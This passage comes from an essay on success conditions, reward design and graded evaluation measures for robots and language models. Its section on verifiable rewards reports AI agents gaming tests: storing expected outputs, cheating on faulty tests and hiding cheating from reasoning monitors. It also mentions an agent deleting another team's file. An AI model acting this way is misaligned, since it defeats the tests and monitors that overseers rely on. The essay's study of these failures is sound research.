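|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 91% | 85% |
| 4 | 34% | 92% | 78% |
| 16 | 81% | 95% | 63% |
| 80 | almost 100% | 96% | 58% |

More searching raises the success rate and lowers the rate of intended behaviour. This is Goodhart's law again, this time for the measure used to judge the reward. The search optimises the reward for the success condition, while training optimises the policy for that reward. Repeating the test with new rollouts and seeds would help reveal whether a score was the best of many only because of noise, but it wouldn't reveal this problem, because the thrower really does meet the success condition 96% of the time.

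A fixed pass mark doesn't prevent this. Under Song and colleagues' 95% rule, A would pass and B would go back to GPT-4 for revision.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse the general problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and an optimiser's objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the optimiser could give up a little of an omitted attribute, use the freed resources to increase an included one, and score higher. For the humanoid, moving the package gently takes time and effort that could make delivery more certain.

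The minimum is not always bad. The theorem also assumes that more of an included attribute always improves the objective, but a success rate can't rise above 100%. Once a gentle policy delivers every package, a rough one can at best tie with it, and the choice between tied policies is arbitrary.

Choosing the reward function with the highest success rate does no harm if the share of successful runs in which the policy does what was intended is the same for every candidate, or rises with the success rate. For example, a humanoid that keeps its balance may deliver more packages and also handle them more gently.

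Song and colleagues' running robot seems to be such a case. When GPT-4's last revision raised the success rate from 90% to 98%, the average size of the robot's joint commands fell from 2.74 to 2.67, the same average as under the human reward. GPT-4 made that revision only because 90% was below the pass mark. With a pass mark of 85%, the loop would have stopped at the earlier reward, which produced aggressive movements.

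Testing more candidate rewards can also help if the score used to select them is closer to what the designer wants. Lee and colleagues varied the number of candidates that RDA tested per round on the package and charger tasks. Going from one candidate to eight raised average alignment from 0.46 to 0.84 and average success from 20% to 100%. RDA selects rewards by GPT-5's scores for the subtasks, so the larger search favoured rewards that fit the instruction better. Part of the gain in alignment may still reflect biases or blind spots that GPT-5 shares with GPT-4.1.

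### What a written condition leaves out

The running robot's success condition covers forward speed, sideways position and body height, but not gait, energy use or the direction the robot faces. A robot that faced backwards while running along the line, or wasted most of its energy on violent leg movements, would pass. Song and colleagues could have included some of these factors in the condition, since the robot's rotation and joint commands were available for GPT-4's rewards.

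The main text's formula doesn't limit drift to one side because it is missing the absolute-value bars, but this probably made little difference. According to the experiment log, the robot drifted towards that side at about 0.11 metres per second on average, or a little over half a metre in five seconds. A typical run would have passed with the bars too.

A more serious misprint affects all nine tasks. The appendix's combined formula for each success condition repeats one part and omits another. The formula for running omits speed, so a robot that stood still would satisfy it. The program must have checked speed anyway, because GPT-4's first reward scored only 10%, even though the robot usually stayed upright and on course. But anyone who rebuilt the tests from the printed formulas would be testing for different conditions.

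Several conditions also leave out things that Song and colleagues had asked GPT-4 for:

| Task | Instruction to GPT-4 | Success condition |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, set speed | Walk stably and smoothly, without jumping or turning in the air | Speed, drift and height only |
| Four-legged robot, walking to a target | Get within 0.2 of the target and stay there | Within 0.5 metres at one moment |
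| Quadcopter, hovering | Keep between 0.8 and 3 metres high | Between 0.5 and 5 metres high |
| Quadcopter, set speed | Keep to a height of 1 metre | Between 0.5 and 5 metres high |

In the last case, the text next to the formula gives a tolerance of 0.2 metres, but the formula allows 5.

The success condition for pushing the ball into the hole even conflicts with the task, because it requires the ball to stay at least 20 centimetres above the ground for the whole run. A ball that dropped through the hole would fail unless something caught it or the run ended before it fell below that height.

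Some of these mismatches are easy to fix once somebody compares the two texts. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) uses structured prompts to reconcile users' task descriptions with expert-written success criteria. This can remove contradictions, but it won't supply a requirement that is missing from both.

### Adding the missing clauses

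A designer who sees the humanoid throw the package can extend the success condition. In the notation of Signal Temporal Logic, the new condition could be

◇(d ≤ 0.1) ∧ □(u ≤ 1)

where d is the horizontal distance between the package and the goal in metres, and u is the package's speed in metres per second. The package must reach the goal at some moment and must never move faster than 1 metre per second, which rules out throwing. For an omission that the designer already knows about, this is usually worth doing.

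A robot that shoves the package with its torso still passes, so the designer has to add a clause requiring hand contact. Hand contact is easy to measure in a simulator, but a physical robot needs sensors to detect it. Each clause also needs a threshold, and a strict one rejects good runs, such as a careful push in which the package slips for an instant and reaches 1.1 metres per second.

These false failures become more common as clauses are added, because a run has to satisfy every clause. If a good run has a 98% chance of satisfying each of ten clauses, and the clauses are independent, it has only a 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, chance of passing. A stricter condition also makes it more likely that every candidate scores zero early in a search. Success rates measured with the old condition are no longer comparable with new ones.

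Noticing what is missing from a success condition is harder. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check formulas in Signal Temporal Logic for a game of capture the flag on a grid. For each formula, participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win the game, whether some such plans could lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the formulas guaranteed a win, so always giving that answer would have scored about 50%.

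Participants did worst on formulas that allowed a loss, the same kind of fault as a success condition that accepts a thrown package. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

Most participants had little or no such training, and all of them judged the formulas only by reading them. A robot designer knows the task better and can look at runs. Still, the result is a reason not to trust a condition just because it looks complete.

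Longer requirements are harder to check, even for specialists. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translated sections of a driving code, averaging 273 words, into temporal logic. Comparing the formulas with the text took so long that the researchers switched to a simpler test. For each formula, they generated one example of driving that broke it and had people judge whether the example also broke the rule in the text. They acknowledge that one example can't show whether a formula accepts and rejects the right behaviour overall.

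To find what a success condition omits, a designer needs a run that the condition accepts but shouldn't. Reward search readily produces such runs because it favours any behaviour that meets the condition. The designer can watch the winning policy's successful runs, add a clause to rule out whatever looks wrong, and search again.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, a process of this kind can leave the person better off after each round of optimisation. The person keeps revising the objective to include the attributes they care about most at that point. The revisions must be frequent, and the optimiser must sacrifice omitted attributes only when it gains something in return. If it can damage them for almost no gain, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

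They also consider an optimiser that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any improvement in the objective is a real improvement. A designer could imitate this by requiring that everything in the scene except the package ends up as it started. That would protect the table in the ball-pushing task, but it wouldn't stop the humanoid from throwing the package, because a throw can leave everything else in place.

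Revising the success condition frequently takes a lot of computing time, because each new clause can change which reward ranks first. Lee and colleagues needed 240 to 360 hours of GPU time for one search on a humanoid task. A designer who finds three omissions and repeats the search after each would use about 1,000 to 1,400 hours across the four searches.

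## What happens when the success check is itself the training reward?

A search over reward functions can exploit a flawed success condition only if a candidate reward leads the policy to the flaw. Developers of language models often train the model directly on the success check instead, which makes the reward and the measure of success identical. This method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, is common for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with an answer key or run code against a set of tests.

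### Why it works for language models

The policy here is the language model, an action is the next piece of text, and a trajectory is a complete answer. The reward is usually 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

A = (r − m) / s

Here, r is the answer's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of eight pass, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group.

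So the method depends on how often the model succeeds before training. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one pass in eight attempts. An untrained robot arm that sinks the ball once in 10,000 runs would get a pass in about one group of eight out of 1,250. Language models have learned from huge amounts of human text, including worked solutions and code, so on many problems they succeed often enough to learn from the check right away. Robot policies that start from random movement rarely succeed at first.

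A pretrained robot policy can still fail to learn from a sparse reward. Schroeder and colleagues tried to steer one towards a particular goal when the instruction was ambiguous. The policy initially reached that goal 2% of the time, and steering it with a sparse reward failed entirely. The dense reward from their video model, SOLE-R1, raised the success rate to a median of 12%. A language model trained with a sparse reward would presumably also fail to improve on problems it never solves.

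### The success rate becomes the training score

With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the expected return is

J = 1 × P(pass) + 0 × P(fail) = P(pass)

which is the success rate. The hovering arm's fault showed up because its success rate fell while its return rose. When the check is the reward, those two curves are the same curve and can't come apart. A high success rate still shows that training worked, in the sense that the model learned to pass. It no longer provides independent evidence that the reward was a good one.

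Testing the model on new problems helps only partly if the same kind of check grades them. For example, a model might work out a few small cases, find a pattern and guess the general answer. If its guesses are usually right, it will also do well on new problems, because only the final answer is graded. A designer who wants valid reasoning needs a different kind of check.

### Five stored answers

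Suppose a developer wants a program that converts any whole number from 1 to 3,999 into Roman numerals, and tests each candidate on 4, 9, 40, 1994 and 2026. One candidate stores the five expected answers and returns nothing for any other number. Another converts numbers properly, except that it writes 900 as DCCCC instead of CM.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Reward if all five must pass | Correct on all 3,999 numbers |
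|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | 5 of 5 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Conversion with one mistake | 4 of 5 | 0 | 90% |

Training on these tests would push the model towards the useless program if it can see the tests or otherwise learn their contents.

Something very similar happened in an experiment by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*. They gave 30 large programming tasks to coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise code on their own. The models' weights stayed fixed. What the agents optimised was the program, and in most set-ups the search favoured versions that passed more of the visible tests. Each visible test covers one feature of the written specification. A second set of tests, which the agents never saw, combines those features without adding new requirements. The measure is

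Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

One agent, asked to write a compiler for the C programming language, produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but it selected the table because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

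Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together, as in a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap between the visible and held-out pass rates as reward hacking, which stretches the term. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) doesn't treat failure on hidden tests as sufficient evidence of hacking, and uses a monitor to look for copied test values in the code. The distinction affects the remedy, because an agent that stores answers may be able to do the task, while an agent with an unfinished database may not be.

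Adding visible tests that combine features had mixed effects. It cut the gap for one database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. (The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about 9 points.)

More optimisation can also widen the gap. In an earlier experiment, Zhao and colleagues had models speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the program alone, and the held-out score was the speed of a full workload that used it. The share of cases where the visible score improved but the held-out score did not rose from 26.4% after 10 rounds of revision to 57.8% after 100.

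The models didn't change during these experiments. For the effect of training, Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark by Thaman (2026), in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. They also cite Khalifa and colleagues, who found that if 1% of the examples in an earlier stage of training contain cheating, later training on verifiable rewards can make cheating rampant.

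### Working code that maintainers would reject

Code can also pass the tests without exploiting them and still not be what anyone wants. The evaluation group METR studied this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, with automated tests that grade each proposed fix. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

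Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

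The models had only one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old, so the share may be lower today. But the result doesn't depend on cheating. The tests didn't measure readability, so training on them doesn't reward a model for writing readable code.

Tests can err in the other direction too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each task that an automated screen had flagged. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work because they require details that the instructions never mention, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best pass rate on the benchmark is 80.3%. A model that solved every sound task would still need to pass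 about a third of the broken ones to reach that score.

When a test is used as the training reward, making it too strict denies reward to some good answers and encourages the model to guess what the test's author had in mind. Making it too loose does more damage, because the model is rewarded for stopping early.

### How often do current models cheat?

Researchers can measure cheating directly by making honest success impossible. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code fails. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test, so passing it always meant cheating. Agents could report the fault instead.

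With one OpenAI model, 4 of 68 agents cheated under the ordinary instructions. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. The added sentence told the agents what the check rewards, without changing the rule or the task. Once agents could also see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

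Cheating can inflate success rates considerably even where honest success is possible. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited attempts by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% without cheating. About 63% of successes were therefore what the designer intended, the same measure used for the thrown package. Explicitly banning cheating, with a threat of automatic failure, reduced it, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

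The most recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rates for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Cheating rate |
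|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order at the top is uncertain because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between 4% and 60% is clear. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than gaming a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was using. The rates therefore don't directly measure the share of a model's test passes that are fake, but they show that heavy cheating isn't inevitable in a capable model.

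### Restoring an independent check

The simplest remedy is to hold some tests back. On 20 hidden tests with randomly chosen numbers, the program with five stored Roman numerals would almost certainly pass none, and the one with a single mistake would pass about 18. This works only while the hidden tests influence neither training nor the choice of model. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data.

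Hidden tests can miss the same bugs as the visible ones, so it helps to build the second check differently. Zhao and colleagues tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler passed all of the more than 900 programs in the standard suite its developers had used, but only 83.3% of the held-out tests. In nearly all the failures, it accepted a faulty program that it should have rejected. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so a random sample of them held back as hidden tests would have missed the problem.

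The solver shouldn't write the second check either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI agents' fixes for slow software. In 17 of 28 accepted fixes, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the unfixed code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix worked.

Another option is to inspect the work instead of running more tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) combined hidden tests with code inspection and checks for changes to the test files. According to Zhao and colleagues, language models that read the code in *EvilGenie* detected cheating better than the hidden tests did. In one of Vaid's experiments, the AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats.

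Long records are much harder to inspect. 杨 (2026), in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准*, describes a test set of 169 agent runs in which the cheat is typically a single command among hundreds. The best model at finding these commands had an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100, where F1 combines the share of cheats found with the share of accusations that are correct. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoids the search by planting shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can recognise when an agent takes one. Detection is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may find others.

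People can review a sample of passing answers, and the sample should be random. When NIST, the US standards institute, looked for cheating in agents' records, people reviewed every case that an automated tool had flagged. That removes false alarms, but as NIST acknowledges, it doesn't find the cases the tool missed. A random sample can catch those too, but it has to be large if fakes are uncommon, as with the rare package throws.

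If a good detector is added to the reward, the model trains against it too, and the detector is no longer an independent check. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. After the monitor was added to the reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

### Keeping true success out of training

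Schroeder and colleagues took the opposite approach with SOLE-R1. The robots received no success labels or true rewards during training, even in simulators that could have supplied them. The researchers used the true signal only afterwards, to check the video model's estimates.

Because estimated and true success were measured separately, the researchers could distinguish two kinds of failure. When GPT-5 or Gemini supplied the rewards, robots often had high estimated success but low true success, which means they had learned to fool the model. With SOLE-R1, failed robots more often scored low on both. The model correctly rated them as failing, but its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from. If the robots had trained on true success, the researchers would have had only one number per task and couldn't have told the two failures apart. SOLE-R1's rewards led to a success rate of at least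 50% on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for GPT-5's.

SOLE-R1 was itself trained on verifiable rewards. For each video frame, its reward was higher the closer its estimate was to the known progress. Its score on that check would have been weak evidence that it was a good source of rewards. Robots' success on tasks absent from SOLE-R1's training is much stronger evidence, because that success was not part of its training signal.

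### Formally checked proofs

Someone might object that all of this concerns weak checks. A model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program can check, step by step, whether it follows from the axioms. One proved statement can cover infinitely many cases. If the task were to prove that the Roman numeral function is right for every number from 1 to 3,999, a function that only stored five answers would fail. A table of all 3,999 correct answers would rightly pass, because it would be correct for every number in the range.

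This objection is largely right. Bugs in the checker and hidden assumptions are possible, but developers can look for both, and the checker leaves far less room for cheating than five tests do. The remaining problem is that the model may have proved the wrong statement.

Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list and prove that its output is always in increasing order. A function that returns an empty list for every input meets this requirement, and the proof is trivial. To rule this out, the statement being proved must also require the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. In mathematics, a mistake in a definition can make a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, and then any conclusion follows. The proof checker correctly accepts such a proof, and the model gets its reward.

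The success–intent gap therefore remains, but it is now in a few lines that people can read before training starts. Reading them may not be enough, since people did poorly when they judged formulas for capture the flag. A developer can also try to prove the statement for obviously wrong solutions, such as the function that returns an empty list. If a proof succeeds, the statement needs another clause.

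## Can graded measures replace a yes-or-no success condition?

A formal proof is either valid or not, but much of what designers want from a robot, such as running fast or driving well, is a matter of degree. To compute a success rate for these goals, designers first have to choose a threshold for success. They can instead grade each run on a scale.

### What a threshold hides

Song and colleagues wanted their four-legged robot to run as fast as possible, but set the success threshold at 2 metres per second. A robot whose speed never drops below 2.01 passes, while one that dips to 1.99 for an instant fails, even though nobody watching could tell the two apart.

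The choice of threshold can also change which reward function scores higher. Suppose one reward trains a policy that always runs at 2.5 metres per second, while another trains a policy that runs at 4 in 80% of its runs and at 1.5 in the rest. The first policy has the higher success rate with a threshold of 2 (100% against 80%), but the lower one with a threshold of 3 (0% against 80%). Average speed needs no threshold and is higher for the second policy (3.5 against 2.5), but it doesn't show that this policy is slow in one run out of five.

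Tasks with a definite end have thresholds too. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) measured the margin by which simulated robots met or missed the success conditions of standard benchmarks. In one LIBERO task, a robot arm has to put a chocolate pudding in a basket. One run passed by 0.056 millimetres and another failed by 14.9 millimetres, and in both the pudding ended up at the edge of the basket.

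In another task, the arm puts two mugs on two plates, and the centre of each mug has to be within 30 millimetres of the centre of its plate. One policy succeeded in all 50 runs and another in 45. The five failures all missed the limit by less than 4 millimetres, with both mugs resting on their plates. If they count as successes, the second policy's success rate rises from 90% to 100%, the same as the first's.

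Some successes were just as doubtful. Benchmarks usually stop a run as soon as the goal is met, so Mensah and Kress-Gazit let a third policy continue for one more second after each of its 47 successes on the mug task. The goal held for the whole second in only 16 of the 47 runs. In one run, the gripper was still holding a mug when the check returned true, and it then lifted the mug back off the plate.

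### Scoring a run by its smallest margin

Signal Temporal Logic, the language of these conditions, can also produce a number. Each inequality becomes a margin, so v ≥ 2 turns into v − 2. Where the formula requires several things at once, through "and" or the box □, the score is the smallest of their margins. Where one of several is enough, through "or" or the diamond ◇, it is the largest. For the running robot this gives

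ρ = min(v − 2, 2 − |y|, z − 0.5)

where the minimum also covers every moment at which each requirement applies. A positive score means that the run passes and a negative one that it fails. Here are two invented runs, sampled once a second:

| Time | Run 1: speed | Run 1: drift | Run 1: height | Run 2: speed | Run 2: drift | Run 2: height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.62 |
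| 2 s | 3.1 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 3 s | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 4 s | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.61 |
| 5 s | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Smallest margin | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.06 | −0.1 | 1.7 | 0.10 |

Run 1 scores 0.06 and passes. Run 2 scores −0.1 and narrowly fails because of a single slow moment. A robot that stood still would score −2. A success rate counts both failures as zero, but the margin distinguishes them, so it can rank rewards early in a search, when no policy succeeds yet.

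Run 1's score comes from its height, although its speed is the more interesting result. The same would happen with the real robot, which averaged 3.75 metres per second under the human-written reward, with its body about 0.61 metres up. Its height margin is at most about 0.11, so any speed above 2.11 metres per second leaves the score unchanged, and the margin still doesn't measure "as fast as possible".

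This happens because the formula compares metres with metres per second. In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out that such a score has no direct physical meaning, and suggest dividing each quantity by its known operating range. If the robot can reach 4 metres per second and its body can rise to 0.6 metres, the largest possible margins above the thresholds of 2 and 0.5 are 2 for speed and 0.1 for height. Dividing by these margins gives Run 1 a score of 0.3 for speed and 0.6 for height, so speed now decides. Dividing by the thresholds instead is also defensible, but it gives 0.3 and 0.12, so height decides again.

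Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, encountered an extreme case with a physical robot arm that pushes a bowl across a table. They required the arm's hand to be high enough to clear the table whenever the arm touches the bowl. A run can meet this requirement by avoiding contact. The contact sensor reads about 20 without contact, and the threshold is 100, so a run without contact scores about 80. Runs with contact score close to 0, because their margins are fractions of a metre. The researchers used this gap to distinguish the two kinds of run. Searching for the policy with the highest average score would have selected one that never touches the bowl.

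Even with comparable units, the score depends only on the worst margin, which Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) call the shadowing problem in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*. A run with five margins of 1 scores the same as a run with one margin of 1 and five of 10. An alternative based on the geometric mean scores these runs 1 and about 7.3, but switching from metres to centimetres can change which of two runs it ranks higher. Varnai and Dimarogonas also prove that no rule for combining margins can have all three of these properties: the right sign, a score of x when every margin is x, and no kinks, which make learning harder.

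Averaging the scores over many runs also lets one bad run cancel out several good ones. In the worst run of the pudding task, the arm put a juice carton in the basket instead and scored −448.5 millimetres. The best placement scored 57.9 millimetres, so in an average that one mistake cancels out nearly eight placements that good. A success rate would count it as one failed run.

A margin also ignores anything its formula leaves out. If the humanoid's package only has to come within 10 centimetres of the goal, a throw that passes exactly over the centre gets the highest possible score.

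### Credit for partial progress

A second kind of graded measure divides the task into stages and records how far each run gets. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested three policies on a pair of arms that pick up two spatulas, flip a pancake and put it on a plate. The weakest policy succeeded in 4 of 23 runs, or 17%. But it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, and nearly all its failures came when it tried to lift the pancake. A designer who saw only the 17% success rate might discard a policy that needs just one stage fixed.

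Partial credit also makes it possible to distinguish policies with fewer trials. Snyder and colleagues compared pairs of policies on five simulated tasks, each with six to eight levels of partial credit. Their sequential test needed 598 runs in total, while the best test for yes-or-no results needed 1,280. On five tasks with physical robots, the totals were 286 and 376. Reducing the number of trials would matter even more when comparing rewards, because each trial may be a full training run.

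Comparing graded scores shows which policy gets further on average, while comparing success rates shows which finishes more often. Snyder and colleagues weight all subtasks equally. If the two spatulas, the flip, the lift and the finished task each counted for a fifth of the score, the weakest pancake policy would score 68%, even though it serves a pancake in only one run out of six.

### How well the robot does it

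Successful runs vary a lot in quality. *RoboGrade* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 2,300 recordings of real robots from 23 sources and found that 38.9% of the successes involved a harmful event, such as a collision or a spill, or at least one repeated attempt.

Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) measured such differences in simulation in *RoboEval*. They tested six policies on eight two-arm tasks, such as lifting a tray, packing a box and turning a valve. Besides success and progress, *RoboEval* has twelve measures, including path length, collisions, dropped objects, the height difference between the two hands, and jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. The policies had learned from human demonstrations instead of rewards, but the measures work for any policy.

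On the box task, the policies π0.5 and ACT succeeded in 54% and 48% of runs, a difference well within the margin of error. But π0.5 moved the robot's hands an average of 4.6 metres per run, with four times as much jerk as ACT, which moved them 1.7 metres. On the tray task, where π0.5 succeeded in 32% of runs and ACT in 26%, the hands differed in height by an average of 14 centimetres under π0.5 and 6 under ACT, compared with 3 when people did the task by remote control. In a block-stacking task, two weaker policies succeeded in 4% and 6% of runs, but the robot collided with itself 23.6 times per run under the first and twice under the second.

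Across the eight tasks, the policy with the highest success rate was also the best on 34 of the 104 other comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that success is a poor proxy for overall quality. But picking one of the six policies at random would give about 17, so success is somewhat informative about the other comparisons.

Measures of quality can mislead when used alone. In the cube-handover task, a policy called GR00T had no slips, but its progress score was 1%, so it probably never held a cube long enough to drop it. Another policy, ACT, moved with less jerk than the human operators on every task, but this reflects smoothing in its learned movements rather than greater skill.

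On every task in RoboEval, success rate still distinguished the policies better than any other single measure, including progress and self-collisions. The researchers judged this by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across policies divided by their average. This statistic favours measures whose average is close to zero. On the box task, the six success rates average 20% and have a coefficient of about 1.1. The failure rates contain the same information, but average 80% and have a coefficient of about 0.3. The result is still plausible, because some of these policies mostly work and others hardly ever do, and success rate separates those well.

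Most of RoboEval's measures need the exact positions and contacts that a simulator provides. According to *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), this limits their use on real robots, and each new task needs its own evaluation code. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, instead used a model that watches a video and estimates at each moment how much of the task is done, from 0 to 1. From this curve they compute several measures. Suppose progress goes 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 1, because the robot drops something and picks it up again. The efficiency is

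final progress × (net progress / total movement) = 1 × 1 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6) = 0.56

A run without the setback would score 1. *Regression* is the average distance below the best level so far. Here that distance is 0.4 at one of five moments and 0 at the others, so regression is 0.08. *Stagnation* is the share of steps in which progress hardly changes.

Ji and colleagues tested five policies on seven long tasks, with 50 runs each. On a task of putting bread in a basket, ACT completed 4% of runs and OpenVLA-OFT 2%, but they failed in different ways. ACT made no noticeable progress in 65% of its steps, compared with 32% for OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT also got three quarters of the way through the task in 84% of its runs, compared with 46% for ACT, but it regressed more, with a regression score of 26 out of 100 against ACT's 16. Improving ACT therefore requires reducing the time it spends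 stalled, while OpenVLA-OFT needs to stop undoing its progress.

Comparing only the successful runs can be unfair. In a task that involved passing a microphone from one hand to the other, a policy called DP had the most efficient successes, scoring 95 to RDT's 85. But DP completed 44% of its runs, while RDT completed all of them. RDT's average therefore includes difficult runs that DP failed and that DP's average leaves out. All these figures also depend on the video model, which correctly distinguished progress from regression in 83% of test cases.

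### Three ways to combine measures

With several measures, a designer can add them up, set limits on some and maximise another, or report them side by side.

Navasardyan and colleagues combine graded measures into a single score. A completed task starts with 5 points, and an incomplete one starts with 4 times the share of stages completed. They subtract half a point for minor harm and 2 points for severe harm. They also subtract half a point for one or two repeated attempts, or 1 point for three or more, and another point if the robot could not recover from a failure. The researchers adjusted these numbers until the scores looked right to people. On 200 pairs of runs, the score matched human preferences 80% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time.

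Choosing training demonstrations by their score can also produce a better policy. In a simulated task of putting objects in a basket, a policy trained on the highest-scoring demonstrations caused harm in 32% of test runs and succeeded in 96%. A policy trained on the same amount of data, chosen only for success, caused harm in 40% and succeeded in 91%. The advantage shrank as the amount of data grew.

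But the scoring depends on value judgements. A robot that completes the task with severe harm and three repeated attempts gets 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 points, while one that stops cleanly three quarters of the way through gets 3, even though some owners would prefer the finished job. In another project, when evaluators had rated two successful runs as equally good, the score agreed in only 35% of cases, mostly because it deducted points for small faults that the evaluators had ignored.

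The choice of weights can turn a ranking upside down. Suppose three rewards lead to policies that deliver packages, and the designer cares about the success rate and about the share of successful runs in which the robot handles the package gently:

| Policy | Success | Gentle | Weights 80/20 | Weights 70/30 | Weights 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 96% | 60% | **88.8** | 85.2 | 78.0 |
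| Moderate | 90% | 80% | 88.0 | **87.0** | 85.0 |
| Careful | 80% | 95% | 83.0 | 84.5 | **87.5** |

The ranking of the two policies reverses when the weights change from 50/50 to 80/20. So the designer still has to choose weights, which is no easier for a metric than for a reward, and a search through hundreds of rewards will exploit a bad choice in the same way. Rescaling a measure has the same effect as changing its weight, which is how a tiny denominator could dominate the human-normalised scores.

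Hard limits avoid some of this, because the designer only has to decide how much rough handling is tolerable, not how many deliveries a broken package is worth. If at least 75% of deliveries must be gentle, the rough policy is ruled out, and the moderate one has the highest success rate of those left. Snyder and colleagues designed their statistical test in the same way. They cap the risk of a false alarm, then trade off the number of trials against the risk of missing a real improvement.

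But a limit is also a threshold, and the first one chosen may be wrong. On a task with a stove, Mensah and Kress-Gazit checked whether the force on the robot stayed below 140 newtons, a figure from a standard for robots that work alongside people. Two policies broke this limit in 42 of 49 and 47 of 50 successful runs, always while pressing the stove's button. The researchers then allowed brief peaks of up to 280 newtons if the force fell back below 140 within half a second. Under this rule, the policies had 15 and 12 violations. Checking a strict limit on a rare harm also takes many runs. About 300 runs without any harm are needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

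### When is a profile enough?

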